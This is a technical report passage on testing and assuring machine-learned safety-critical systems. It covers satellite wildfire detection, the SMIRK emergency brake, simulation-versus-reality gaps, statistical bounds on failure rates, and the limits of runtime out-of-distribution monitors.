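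Timings for a classifier may also mislead a team that deploys a detector. On one accelerator Shin tested, a detector that produced 2.82 MB of raw output per image ran no faster with more processor cores, because all the cores sent their results over the same connection.

Engineers sometimes save time by changing the model's input. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes a wildfire detector on nine commercial satellites. The detector has to process each batch of eight image tiles in under 150 milliseconds on a Jetson Xavier NX limited to 10 watts, and the fastest version took 65 milliseconds. To reduce the total delay, the engineers feed it uncalibrated sensor readings, even though this makes it more sensitive to sensor noise.

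### The satellite wildfire detector

An earlier wildfire project followed AMLAS through all six stages, so it is a useful example of how teams handle hardware in practice. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents the safety case for a network that would run on small satellites over Oregon and send text alerts to the ground. York developed the case with Craft Prospect, a Glasgow space company.

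The satellites had not flown, so the team used a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which a real computer processes simulated inputs. *A Modular Toolbox for On-Board Data Processing and Information Extraction* (Ireland, Donnell and colleagues, 2022) identifies the computer as a development kit for the Unibap iX5-100. Hardware had already influenced the design. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, guidance based on the project, explains that limited memory and power usually call for a smaller network. It adds that the satellite must prepare images as the team did during development, including cropping them into small tiles and selecting three spectral bands.

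Ireland and colleagues gave the system 5 seconds to process each image. They measured 3.57 seconds for the network to produce its fire mask and 4.84 seconds for the whole chain, so timing the network alone would have missed about a quarter of the delay. The margin is only 0.16 seconds, and they do not report a worst case. The 5-second limit also looks too long. The satellite would pass over 35.7 km of ground in that time, but an image covers at most 32.5 km. To avoid gaps, the system would need a new image about every 4.6 seconds, which is faster than the chain ran.

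To test accuracy, the team simulated passes over Oregon using real images from another satellite, Landsat-8. They could not find reliable reference data from the same time, so they judged the detections by eye under three sets of rules. On a pass with 921 detections, they counted between 0 and 7 missed fires and between 0 and 96 false detections, depending on how strict the rules were.

The low number of missed fires is encouraging, but false alarms are a bigger problem than the safety case suggests. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the system met its limit of 52 false alarms a month under the two more lenient sets of rules and narrowly missed it under the strictest. But the counts they compared with this monthly limit come from a single pass. The 27 false detections under the middle set would alone use up about half the monthly allowance, although the test day had unusually many fires.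 Ireland and colleagues had earlier reported 53 under moderate rules, and neither paper explains the difference.

The published results also don't compare the network's outputs for the same images on the development machine and the satellite computer. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether an error came from the network, the image preparation or the hardware. Such a comparison is feasible even in orbit. *Deploying artificial intelligence capabilities by hybridizing a neural network on a satellite* (2023) describes a comparison for an image classifier on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, where engineers moved part of the calculation to a reconfigurable chip. The original and modified versions performed identically on 100 images taken in orbit, though a sample that small could miss a change affecting up to about 3% of images.

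The wildfire simulation also could not test the satellite's own camera. York's guidance suggests adding sensor faults and the effects of radiation on electronics to such simulations, but the safety case reports no test of either. Hawkins and colleagues planned to develop the deployment part of the case further once the project reached that phase.

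## How is the integrated system tested, and how much can the tests show?

To find out whether the car stops at a junction, testers have to put the whole car into situations where a mistake would matter, as the 2021 version of AMLAS requires. Rerunning the verification tests on the car's computer cannot show this.

### Choosing scenarios and judging results

An operational scenario describes a sequence of interactions between a system, its users and its surroundings, and among the system's own parts. Hawkins and colleagues ask for scenarios that could really occur during the system's life and are relevant to its safety requirements. For a system that diagnoses eye disease, they suggest using clinical pathways, the routes that patients follow through care. Engineers must explain in the deployment argument (J6.1) how they identified their scenarios.

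For the stop-sign car, the team could start from the hazard, a car entering a junction at speed, and list what might cause it. A parked lorry could hide the sign until the car is 40 metres away, or a wet road could lengthen the braking distance. Each cause becomes a scenario with specific speeds, distances and weather. The scenarios should also include roads without a stop sign, because a car that mistakes a billboard for a stop sign and brakes hard could cause a crash behind it. Accident reports and recorded drives can help the team find causes it hasn't thought of.

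The tester then checks whether the car stopped before the line, not how many frames the detector got right. The car may stop safely despite a few missed frames. It may also overrun the line even with a perfect detector, if the decision component waits for too many frames to agree.

### What each kind of test can reveal

Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the actual system, or with real hardware in the loop, because the results come closest to what will happen in operation. Where this is impractical, they allow teams to combine hardware with simulation. For the stop-sign car, the main options are:

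| Method | How it works | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The driving software runs in a virtual world | Whether the car stops in thousands of rare or dangerous situations | Errors caused by real sensors, brakes and computers |
| Hardware in the loop | Real parts, such as the car's computer, receive simulated inputs | Late answers and conversion errors | Whether the simulated inputs resemble the road |
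| Closed track | The whole car drives on a private road | Real stopping distances | Most of the weather, signs and traffic it will meet |
| Supervised trial | The system works in real conditions, and a person can overrule it | Situations that nobody planned | What would have happened if the person had not stepped in |
| Shadow deployment | The new system receives live inputs, but its outputs control nothing | Missed signs and false detections in ordinary traffic | The consequences of the system's own actions |

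In a supervised trial, the person supervising the system sees its output and may be influenced by it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an eye-disease system that advises a hospital's clinicians for six months while they make the diagnoses. If a clinician agrees with the system, that may be because it is right or because its advice swayed the clinician. In a shadow deployment, nobody has to see the output, so the clinician's diagnosis is an independent comparison.

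Shadow deployment is also the cheapest way to collect a large, realistic sample of inputs. Engineers could install the stop-sign detector in cars with human drivers and look for places where the driver stopped but the detector found no sign. They would not find signs that both the driver and the detector missed, and they could not observe how the car would behave after its own mistakes. If it braked late, for example, the detector would receive images of the junction from a position that the human driver never reached.

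Readers cannot tell exactly which parts of a test are real from the name of the method. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, recommend recording this separately for the road scene, other road users, sensing, location, vehicle motion and control computer. For example, a "hardware in the loop" test with a real computer and simulated images gives good evidence about timing but weak evidence about how the system performs in fog.

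### When simulation and reality disagree

A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world gives false confidence, because the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. A harder one produces false alarms that waste engineers' time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both problems in the same simulator.

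The researchers drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, then repeated the runs in a simulation of the car and track. They also drove the real car with simulated sensor data, and with real sensor data that had virtual objects added. They tested two driving systems. One detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The other was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering and speed commands. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

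| Driving system and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulated car also turned left in a circle 45% too tight, but sensing was the bigger problem. When the researchers gave the first system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. Using a real car with simulated images did not help the camera network.

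The samples are small and come from a toy-sized car, and the researchers acknowledge that their simple graphics may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators, though perhaps of a different size. A carmaker can't use the results to work out how wrong its own simulator is, but they show that the errors can go in either direction.

It also shows why easy runs are not enough to validate a simulator. On an easier track, with obstacles in plain view, both systems passed every run under all four methods, so a team that compared only those runs would have found perfect agreement. Engineers therefore need matched runs near the limit of what the car can do, including some that it fails, to support the claim that simulations represent the operational system (G6.5).

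They also need to compare safety outcomes, such as collisions, between the simulator and the real world. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 107 measured sensor data or perception, but only 34 measured safety outcomes. Realistic images help, but they do not establish that the car will stop both in the simulator and on the road. For the stop-sign car, the team could drive the same approaches on a track and in the simulator, and compare where the car stops and how often it fails to stop.

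A simulation that matches real tests in dry weather may not match them in fog, so the argument has to cover each condition in which the team relies on simulation. Three of the reviewed studies used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray around real sensors. A chamber with measured visibility could also help the stop-sign team convert a fog level of ε = 0.5 into metres of visibility. Timing has had even less attention, as only two of the 235 studies modelled delays in the computing hardware.

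### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, with its code and data. They believe it was the first full application of AMLAS without its developers' involvement. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. The team designed it for rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

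First, a radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the detection before the car brakes. The cage contains a second network, which rejects images unlike the training data, and simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. It is meant to prevent ghost braking, which is emergency braking for something other than a pedestrian. It cannot catch a missed pedestrian, because it only checks objects that the first network has identified as pedestrians.

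The team built scenarios by varying six factors, which were the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and crossing angle. Using a few values for each factor gave 2,430 combinations, which the team reduced to 25 with pairwise testing. This method aims to include every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, in at least one test. Another 13 scenarios replaced the pedestrian with a cube, cone, pyramid or sphere. The team also repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values.

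The 25 scenarios cannot cover every combination of pedestrian appearance and crossing angle, although Borg and colleagues describe the coverage as complete. Six appearances and five angles make 30 combinations, and each scenario covers only one. In the published list, only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and that pedestrian is not a child.

SMIRK began to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision. It never braked for a shape, and the varied repeats also passed. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, within the limit of 100. Yet the car hit the pedestrian in two scenarios:

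- With the pedestrian starting 15 metres away, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 metres per second to 3.11 at impact.
- With the pedestrian starting 20 metres away and running towards the car, the speed fell only from 16 metres per second to 15.99.

Both runs count as passes, because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. The second result looks odd because the car barely slowed, which Borg and colleagues note but do not explain. The car and pedestrian were closing at about 19 metres per second, so they had roughly a second before impact. Even moderate braking in that time would have slowed the car by several metres per second. Neither collision appears in their erroneous behaviour log, which covers mistakes by the networks. The networks had recognised the pedestrian both times, so only a test of the whole system could reveal the problem.

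Model errors can also be harmless to the system. In the model tests, a predicted box that overlapped the true one by less than half counted as a false positive, even if it contained part of a real pedestrian and braking would still have been the right response.

On verification images of objects within 80 metres, the safety cage cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Over 90% of the extra misses across the whole verification set were images of one figure, a male construction worker. Once the cage rejects an object, even wrongly, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

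With the cage active, the component also appears to break one of its requirements. As written, the requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss in five consecutive frames, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. The rate was 0.13% for the detector alone and 2.3% with the cage, which meets only the 3% limit.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes varied little apart from the clouds, so they contained few kinds of object that the detector could mistake for a pedestrian. They also note that all pedestrians had the same radar signature and all shapes shared a simpler one, which may have affected the results. They expect that data management and deployment would change the most in a safety case for a real vehicle. The team did not have to make the hardest claim about simulation, that the simulator resembles a real road, because SMIRK's operating environment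 is the simulator itself.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that reduces this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

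For the stop-sign car, one trial could be one approach to a sign. After 300 approaches without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 1%. To support a target of one miss in a million approaches, the car needs about three million approaches without a miss, or about 4.7 million if it misses one sign. SMIRK braked in all 50 pedestrian runs, including the varied repeats, which would give a bound of about 6% if those runs were a random sample of real encounters. They were not, so the runs do not support even that bound.

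The bound assumes that trials are independent, which is easy to overlook. At 30 frames a second, a camera records three million frames in 28 hours, but successive frames of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together, as do repeated drives past one sign in the same weather. If trials came in groups of ten that always had the same result, three million of them would be equivalent to only 300,000 independent trials, and the bound would be ten in a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one failed.

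The trials must also match the conditions of use. If one approach in a thousand is in fog, three million random approaches include about 3,000 in fog. Even if all of those succeed, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as about one in a thousand. That may be acceptable when averaged over a year, but not in a town where it is foggy every morning. Testers can run extra trials in fog if they know how common fog is and weight the results accordingly.

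Simulation makes three million trials practical, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated car. In the model-car experiment, the depth-sensor system had no failures in eight simulated runs and four in eight real ones. Another million simulated successes would have brought the bound close to zero without making the real car safer.

Road tests avoid that problem but take too long. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues write that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence.

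### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/n bound does not use anything engineers knew before the test, such as the record of a similar system. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which the test results then update. Choosing the prior is difficult. When there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns, and a convenient choice could make a dangerous system look safe.

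Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to specify only the part of the prior that they can defend. It then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that part gives the least confidence in the system. Earlier versions covered equipment such as nuclear protection systems and assumed that no failures occurred during testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a more general form that allows for failures, because AI systems fail in operation.

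A simple case shows what the method can achieve. Suppose engineers have confidence θ that the car misses at most one sign in ten million (ε = 10⁻⁷), and want 95% confidence that it misses at most one in a million (b = 10⁻⁶). The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After *n* approaches without a miss, their confidence in meeting the target is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

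| Initial confidence in one in ten million | Approaches without a miss needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the required testing by almost three-quarters, but weak evidence requires more testing than the simple bound does. The engineers also need evidence that the failure rate is below the target. If they can defend only 90% confidence in the target of one in a million, no number of successful trials will raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%, because the worst-case prior has failure rates just below and just above the target, too close together to distinguish by testing.

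Even the best case in the table requires far more testing than most programmes complete before release. A manufacturer with a target this strict will therefore have to release the car with only part of the evidence and collect the rest in service. It can limit the risk by starting with a few cars and adding more as safe operation accumulates, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises their version, in which conservative Bayesian predictions determine how far each stage can go.

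A fleet builds up trials quickly. If 1,000 cars each meet 30 stop signs a day, they complete three million approaches in 100 days. But if the manufacturer updates the detector every month, no version will reach three million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* also describes methods for carrying evidence over from an older version, but they depend on assumptions, such as the assumption that the update improved the detector.

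The count is also only as accurate as the monitoring. If a car misses a stop sign at an empty junction, it drives on without harm, and the manufacturer will record a success unless a monitor detects the miss.

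## How can a system tell that its inputs no longer match the assumptions?

When the stop-sign detector misses a sign, its output is the same as on a road that has no sign. To detect the mistake, the car needs a runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation. Some monitors check a condition that engineers have written down and a sensor can measure. Others use statistics to test whether the inputs still resemble the development data, and these are much less reliable.

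### Turning an assumption into a check

For a computer to check "daylight only", engineers must choose a quantity to measure, a threshold and a response. Suppose the verification data include no images taken in less than 400 lux, about the light at sunrise on a clear day. If the car's light meter can read up to 10% too high, a reading of 440 lux could mean a true level of 400, so the threshold has to be 440. The engineers might also require two seconds of low readings, so that driving under a bridge does not trigger an alarm. The car would then ask the driver to take over if the meter reads below 440 lux for two seconds.

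Each choice has a drawback. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 50 metres into a dark tunnel before the alarm. The safety margin in the threshold causes some alarms in acceptable light. The meter measures the light at the car, but the sign may be in deep shade.

Other assumptions about the car range from easy to impossible to check:

| Assumption | Possible check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
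| The car runs the verified software library | Compare version numbers at start-up | Very little |
| Fog never exceeds ε = 0.5 | Measure visibility | Somebody has to convert ε into metres |
| Road images resemble the development images | Compare them statistically | The answer depends on which features the engineers compare |
| No snow covers the lens | None, if nobody wrote the assumption down | Only a general-purpose monitor might notice |

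Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, made this translation for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They listed four operating conditions: distinctive runway markings, an aircraft inside the normal approach path of exactly one runway, a fully visible runway, and clear daylight. The approach path became six numerical ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply all six values in flight. The monitor did not check the other three conditions, partly because the data set had no record of weather or lighting. Before any flight, the researchers also used the ranges to find and remove the 36% of training images that lay outside them.

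When inputs are already lists of numbers, engineers can store the smallest and largest value of each feature in the development data and reject any input with a value outside that range. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, warns in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that large regions inside these limits may contain no data. For instance, if the developers collected images in fog at noon and in clear air at dusk, fog at dusk would be within the limits for both visibility and time of day, although no image showed that combination. An input just outside a limit may also be harmless, but any particular amount of leeway is hard to justify.

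If a condition is hard to measure, engineers can restrict the system to a narrower condition that is easy to measure, or change the surroundings. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, gives the example of installing extra lamps so that there is always enough light. This is practical in a nuclear plant but not on a public road.

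### Scoring one input at a time

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. No sensor measures whether an image resembles the training images, so the score has to be calculated, and there are several ways to do this.

One is to measure distance in feature space. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, just before it produces an answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, which in squared form is:

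D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the feature list for input x, μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose two features are unrelated, and one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 4. An input 4 units from the average along the first feature has D² = 16, which is very unusual, while the same distance along the second gives D² = 1, which is ordinary.

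Another approach uses reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. If developers train it only on normal images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can serve as the score. SMIRK's safety cage works this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from York, notes that the method is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training data.

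Scores can also come from the model's outputs. A classifier produces a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest score is the highest probability. The energy score uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which keeps information that the probabilities lose. For example, logits of 12 and 8 give the same highest probability, 98.2%, as logits of 2 and −2, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The logarithms are about 12.0 and 2.0, so a detector could reject the second input for its weak evidence despite its high probability.

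A density model estimates how common each input would be in the training data, but a rare input isn't necessarily a foreign one. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2. A perfect density model of the normal inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is far more likely to be normal.

All these detectors can respond to a single frame, so at 30 frames a second the delay is about 33 milliseconds plus the time to calculate the score. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report the calculation time and even fewer consider the worst case. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts a chosen share of normal inputs, which determines the false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold catches more foreign inputs but rejects more normal ones.

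Li and colleagues measured this trade-off for 14 image classifiers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, scores based on logits missed over 60% of the foreign images on average. A car's camera supplies 30 images a second, so rejecting 5% of them in normal conditions would mean about 1.5 false alarms every second.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one frame in 1,000 is outside the detector's scope. Suppose also that a monitor is much better than those in the experiment, so that it catches 95% of these frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. A million frames then produce:

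- 950 correct alarms, from 1,000 frames outside the scope
- 49,950 false alarms, from 999,000 frames inside it

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct. At 30 frames a second, the car gets about 1.5 false alarms every second. In general, if a share π of inputs is out of scope, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are correct is:

dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

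When π is small, improving the detection rate hardly helps, and the false-alarm rate matters much more. Even if a monitor caught every out-of-scope frame, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%, and the car would still get a false alarm every 35 seconds. A limit of one false alarm per 100 hours of driving allows only one false alarm in 10.8 million frames.

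Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector. For a car, engineers should also convert this to false alarms per hour, because a per-frame rate can seem low even when false alarms are frequent.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces the problem of false alarms. If frames were independent, five false alarms in succession would occur about once in 30 hours. The wait would delay the response by 167 milliseconds, or about 4 metres of travel at 25 metres per second. But low sun can stay in view for minutes, and if it causes one false alarm, it will probably cause hundreds.

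Frames outside the scope also come in groups, since fog lasts much longer than the thirtieth of a second between frames. The monitor in this example would raise an alarm on 95% of frames during a foggy minute and 5% during a clear one, so a group of frames can provide much better evidence of fog than any single frame.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A two-sample test compares a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one measured quantity, such as image brightness. For every value v, it takes the share of the reference batch at or below v, F_ref(v), and the share of the recent batch at or below v, F_new(v). The result is the largest gap between them:

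D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

Suppose five reference frames have brightness values of 52, 58, 61, 67 and 70, and five recent frames have values of 41, 45, 49, 51 and 63. A few rows show how the gap changes:

| Brightness v | Reference frames at or below v | Recent frames at or below v | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 58 | 40% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 63 | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

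Four of the five recent frames are darker than every reference frame, so D is 0.8. Two batches of five from the same source would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time, so a test with the usual 5% limit would not raise an alarm.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive. For two batches of n independent frames, the 5% threshold is roughly 1.36√(2/n). With 50 frames in each, it is 0.27, so a gap of 0.8 would trigger an alarm. If an ageing camera produced a gap of only 0.1, the test would need about 370 frames per batch to have an even chance of detecting it. The camera records that many in 12 seconds, but they would be nearly identical. Sampling one frame every 10 seconds would make them more independent, but collecting 370 would take about an hour.

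An hour is too long to wait to detect sudden fog, but short enough for a camera that fades over months. If each car ran one such test an hour, it would have a false alarm about once in 20 hours of driving, and a fleet with 1,000 cars on the road would have about 50 false alarms an hour. Testing four unrelated properties instead of one would raise the chance of at least one false alarm per round from 5% to about 19%, unless the engineers tightened each threshold.

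Very large batches, by contrast, can trigger alarms over changes that are unlikely to affect safety. With a million independent frames, a gap of 0.002 is enough. The engineers should therefore decide how large a change would matter before they choose the batch size.

The test handles only one quantity, so it needs a summary of each image. According to Hodge and colleagues, the company Striveworks uses an autoencoder to reduce the data, then applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up squared gaps across the whole range instead of using only the largest gap. A summary can miss the important change. For example, a brightness test will not detect a new style of sign that leaves the overall brightness the same.

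The training data may be a poor reference batch. Developers often add extra examples of rare conditions to it, so ordinary driving will differ from it even on the first day. The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that such a shift need not affect the model, because each input may still be consistent with the training data. For the stop-sign car, a sample of frames from supervised trials would probably be a better reference than a training set with extra examples of fog.

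No test on inputs alone can detect every kind of distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each one does not, from concept shift, in which the right answers change. If a government gave an existing road sign a new meaning, images of it would look the same. Engineers would need new labels or knowledge of the law to discover that the model's answers were now wrong.

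### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject inputs outside the model's scope, which they define as the set of inputs on which that particular model is correct. They object to monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs instead, because a model can be correct on an unfamiliar image and wrong on an ordinary one.

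They support this with an experiment. They combined three sets of ordinary images with 27 sets of unusual ones, which contained new kinds of object, altered images or deliberate attacks, and tested two networks on each combination. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Even for new kinds of object, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered images and attacks. It also rejected many correct answers. When they doubled the brightness of a set of images, for example, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every error.

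On the road, perfect out-of-distribution detection could catch a far smaller share of errors than in this experiment, because unfamiliar images are much rarer. For example, a stop-sign detector might only just meet SR1, failing in 5% of familiar frames. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector fails on all of these, a million frames contain 49,950 failures on familiar frames and 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. Out-of-distribution detection would catch only those 1,000, about 2% of the failures.

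Li and colleagues argue that a model trained only on normal data may lack the information a detector needs. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect images of dogs by their Mahalanobis distance. A dog image had a larger distance than a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them. Larger models did better, but even the largest one tested could not distinguish some foreign images from familiar ones.

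One reply, which Guérin and colleagues propose themselves, is to keep the methods and judge them by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, adopts the same definition. Judging monitors by errors also suggests a better way to build them. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including images that the model gets wrong. Leaving those images out takes almost no extra effort. When Guérin and colleagues did this for one type of monitor, it caught slightly more errors (77% instead of 75%), with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

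Another approach is to predict danger directly. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) uses predicted paths to estimate whether a vehicle will break a formal safety rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles. The monitor adjusts its uncertainty estimates and continues learning as conditions change. In two case studies on race cars, it caught most collisions in good time and lost less precision than alternatives. This approach avoids alarms about inputs that are new but harmless, but it depends on information about where the hazards are. If the stop-sign detector has missed a sign, the predicted path may look safe.

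Some monitors check only the features that matter for the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A general detector might raise an alarm under a black ceiling, although the colour has no effect on collisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking that the relevant features are present when an aircraft is landing. Analysts first identify the internal features that the model uses to estimate the aircraft's position. If those features are missing for a new image, the system discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence is high. This check depends on the analysts identifying the right features.

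Out-of-distribution detection can also be defended on more modest grounds. Hodge and colleagues accept that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, but the safety case was built for a particular operating environment and offers no guarantee outside it. An alarm means that the evidence may no longer apply, whether or not the model is wrong. This is a good reason to keep such a monitor for the assumptions log. But the objection still means that the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the model's answer is right.

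### What recent benchmarks found

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on the same runway detector. The first checked the six approach ranges. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of variety in the pixels) with their distributions in the training data. The third compared the model's internal values with the ranges of those values when the model was right. The detector was a small, fast model trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct box.

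They measured safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct answers rejected), each as a share of all images. The last column follows from their figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach ranges | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
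| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Of the answers that passed all three checks, 17.7% were still wrong. The image-property check was hardly better than random rejection on this test set.

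The image-property check was more useful when the researchers added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. In the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the check rejected all of them, while the monitor of internal values caught only about one error in 17. In the heaviest fog, the check missed errors on 1.2% of images, but it rejected 95% of all images although the model was right on 71%. With a medium level of blur that imitates frosted glass, the model was wrong on 39% of images, and the check caught less than a sixth of those errors.

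The monitors were deliberately simple and the runway model was fairly weak, so improved versions may do much better, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use. A single detection rate is also a poor summary of a monitor's performance, because in their tests the same monitor caught every error in one kind of degraded image and few in another.

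The three measures weight all errors equally, though some would never lead to harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a driving monitor with a framework that can give more weight to hazardous errors. Such weighting suits the stop-sign car, because missing a sign at 20 metres is far worse than missing one at 200. The paper's experiment relies on a separate monitor to detect when a vehicle leaves its intended operating conditions, so the results do not cover failures of that monitor.

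### Assuring the monitor itself

A monitor that can make a car stop, or fail to do so, is part of the safety argument. If it is a learned model, it has all the problems of the model it monitors. Adelard makes this point about confidence measures and about out-of-distribution monitors, which detect unfamiliar inputs. It advises against relying heavily on these monitors at present, and warns engineers not to interpret a model's confidence value as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

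Detectors also differ in how independent they are of the model they monitor. A detector that uses the model's own features needs little extra computing, but Hodge and colleagues note that its performance is closely tied to the model's. A separate network is less dependent on the model, although it may use the same camera and training data. If neither network was trained on images with snow on the lens, both may fail together.

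Developers can apply the AMLAS stages to a learned monitor too, with its own requirements, data and verification. They also have to test it on the car's computer, because converting the stop-sign detector to 8-bit numbers changes its features and logits, and therefore the monitor's scores. A threshold chosen on the development machine may then no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

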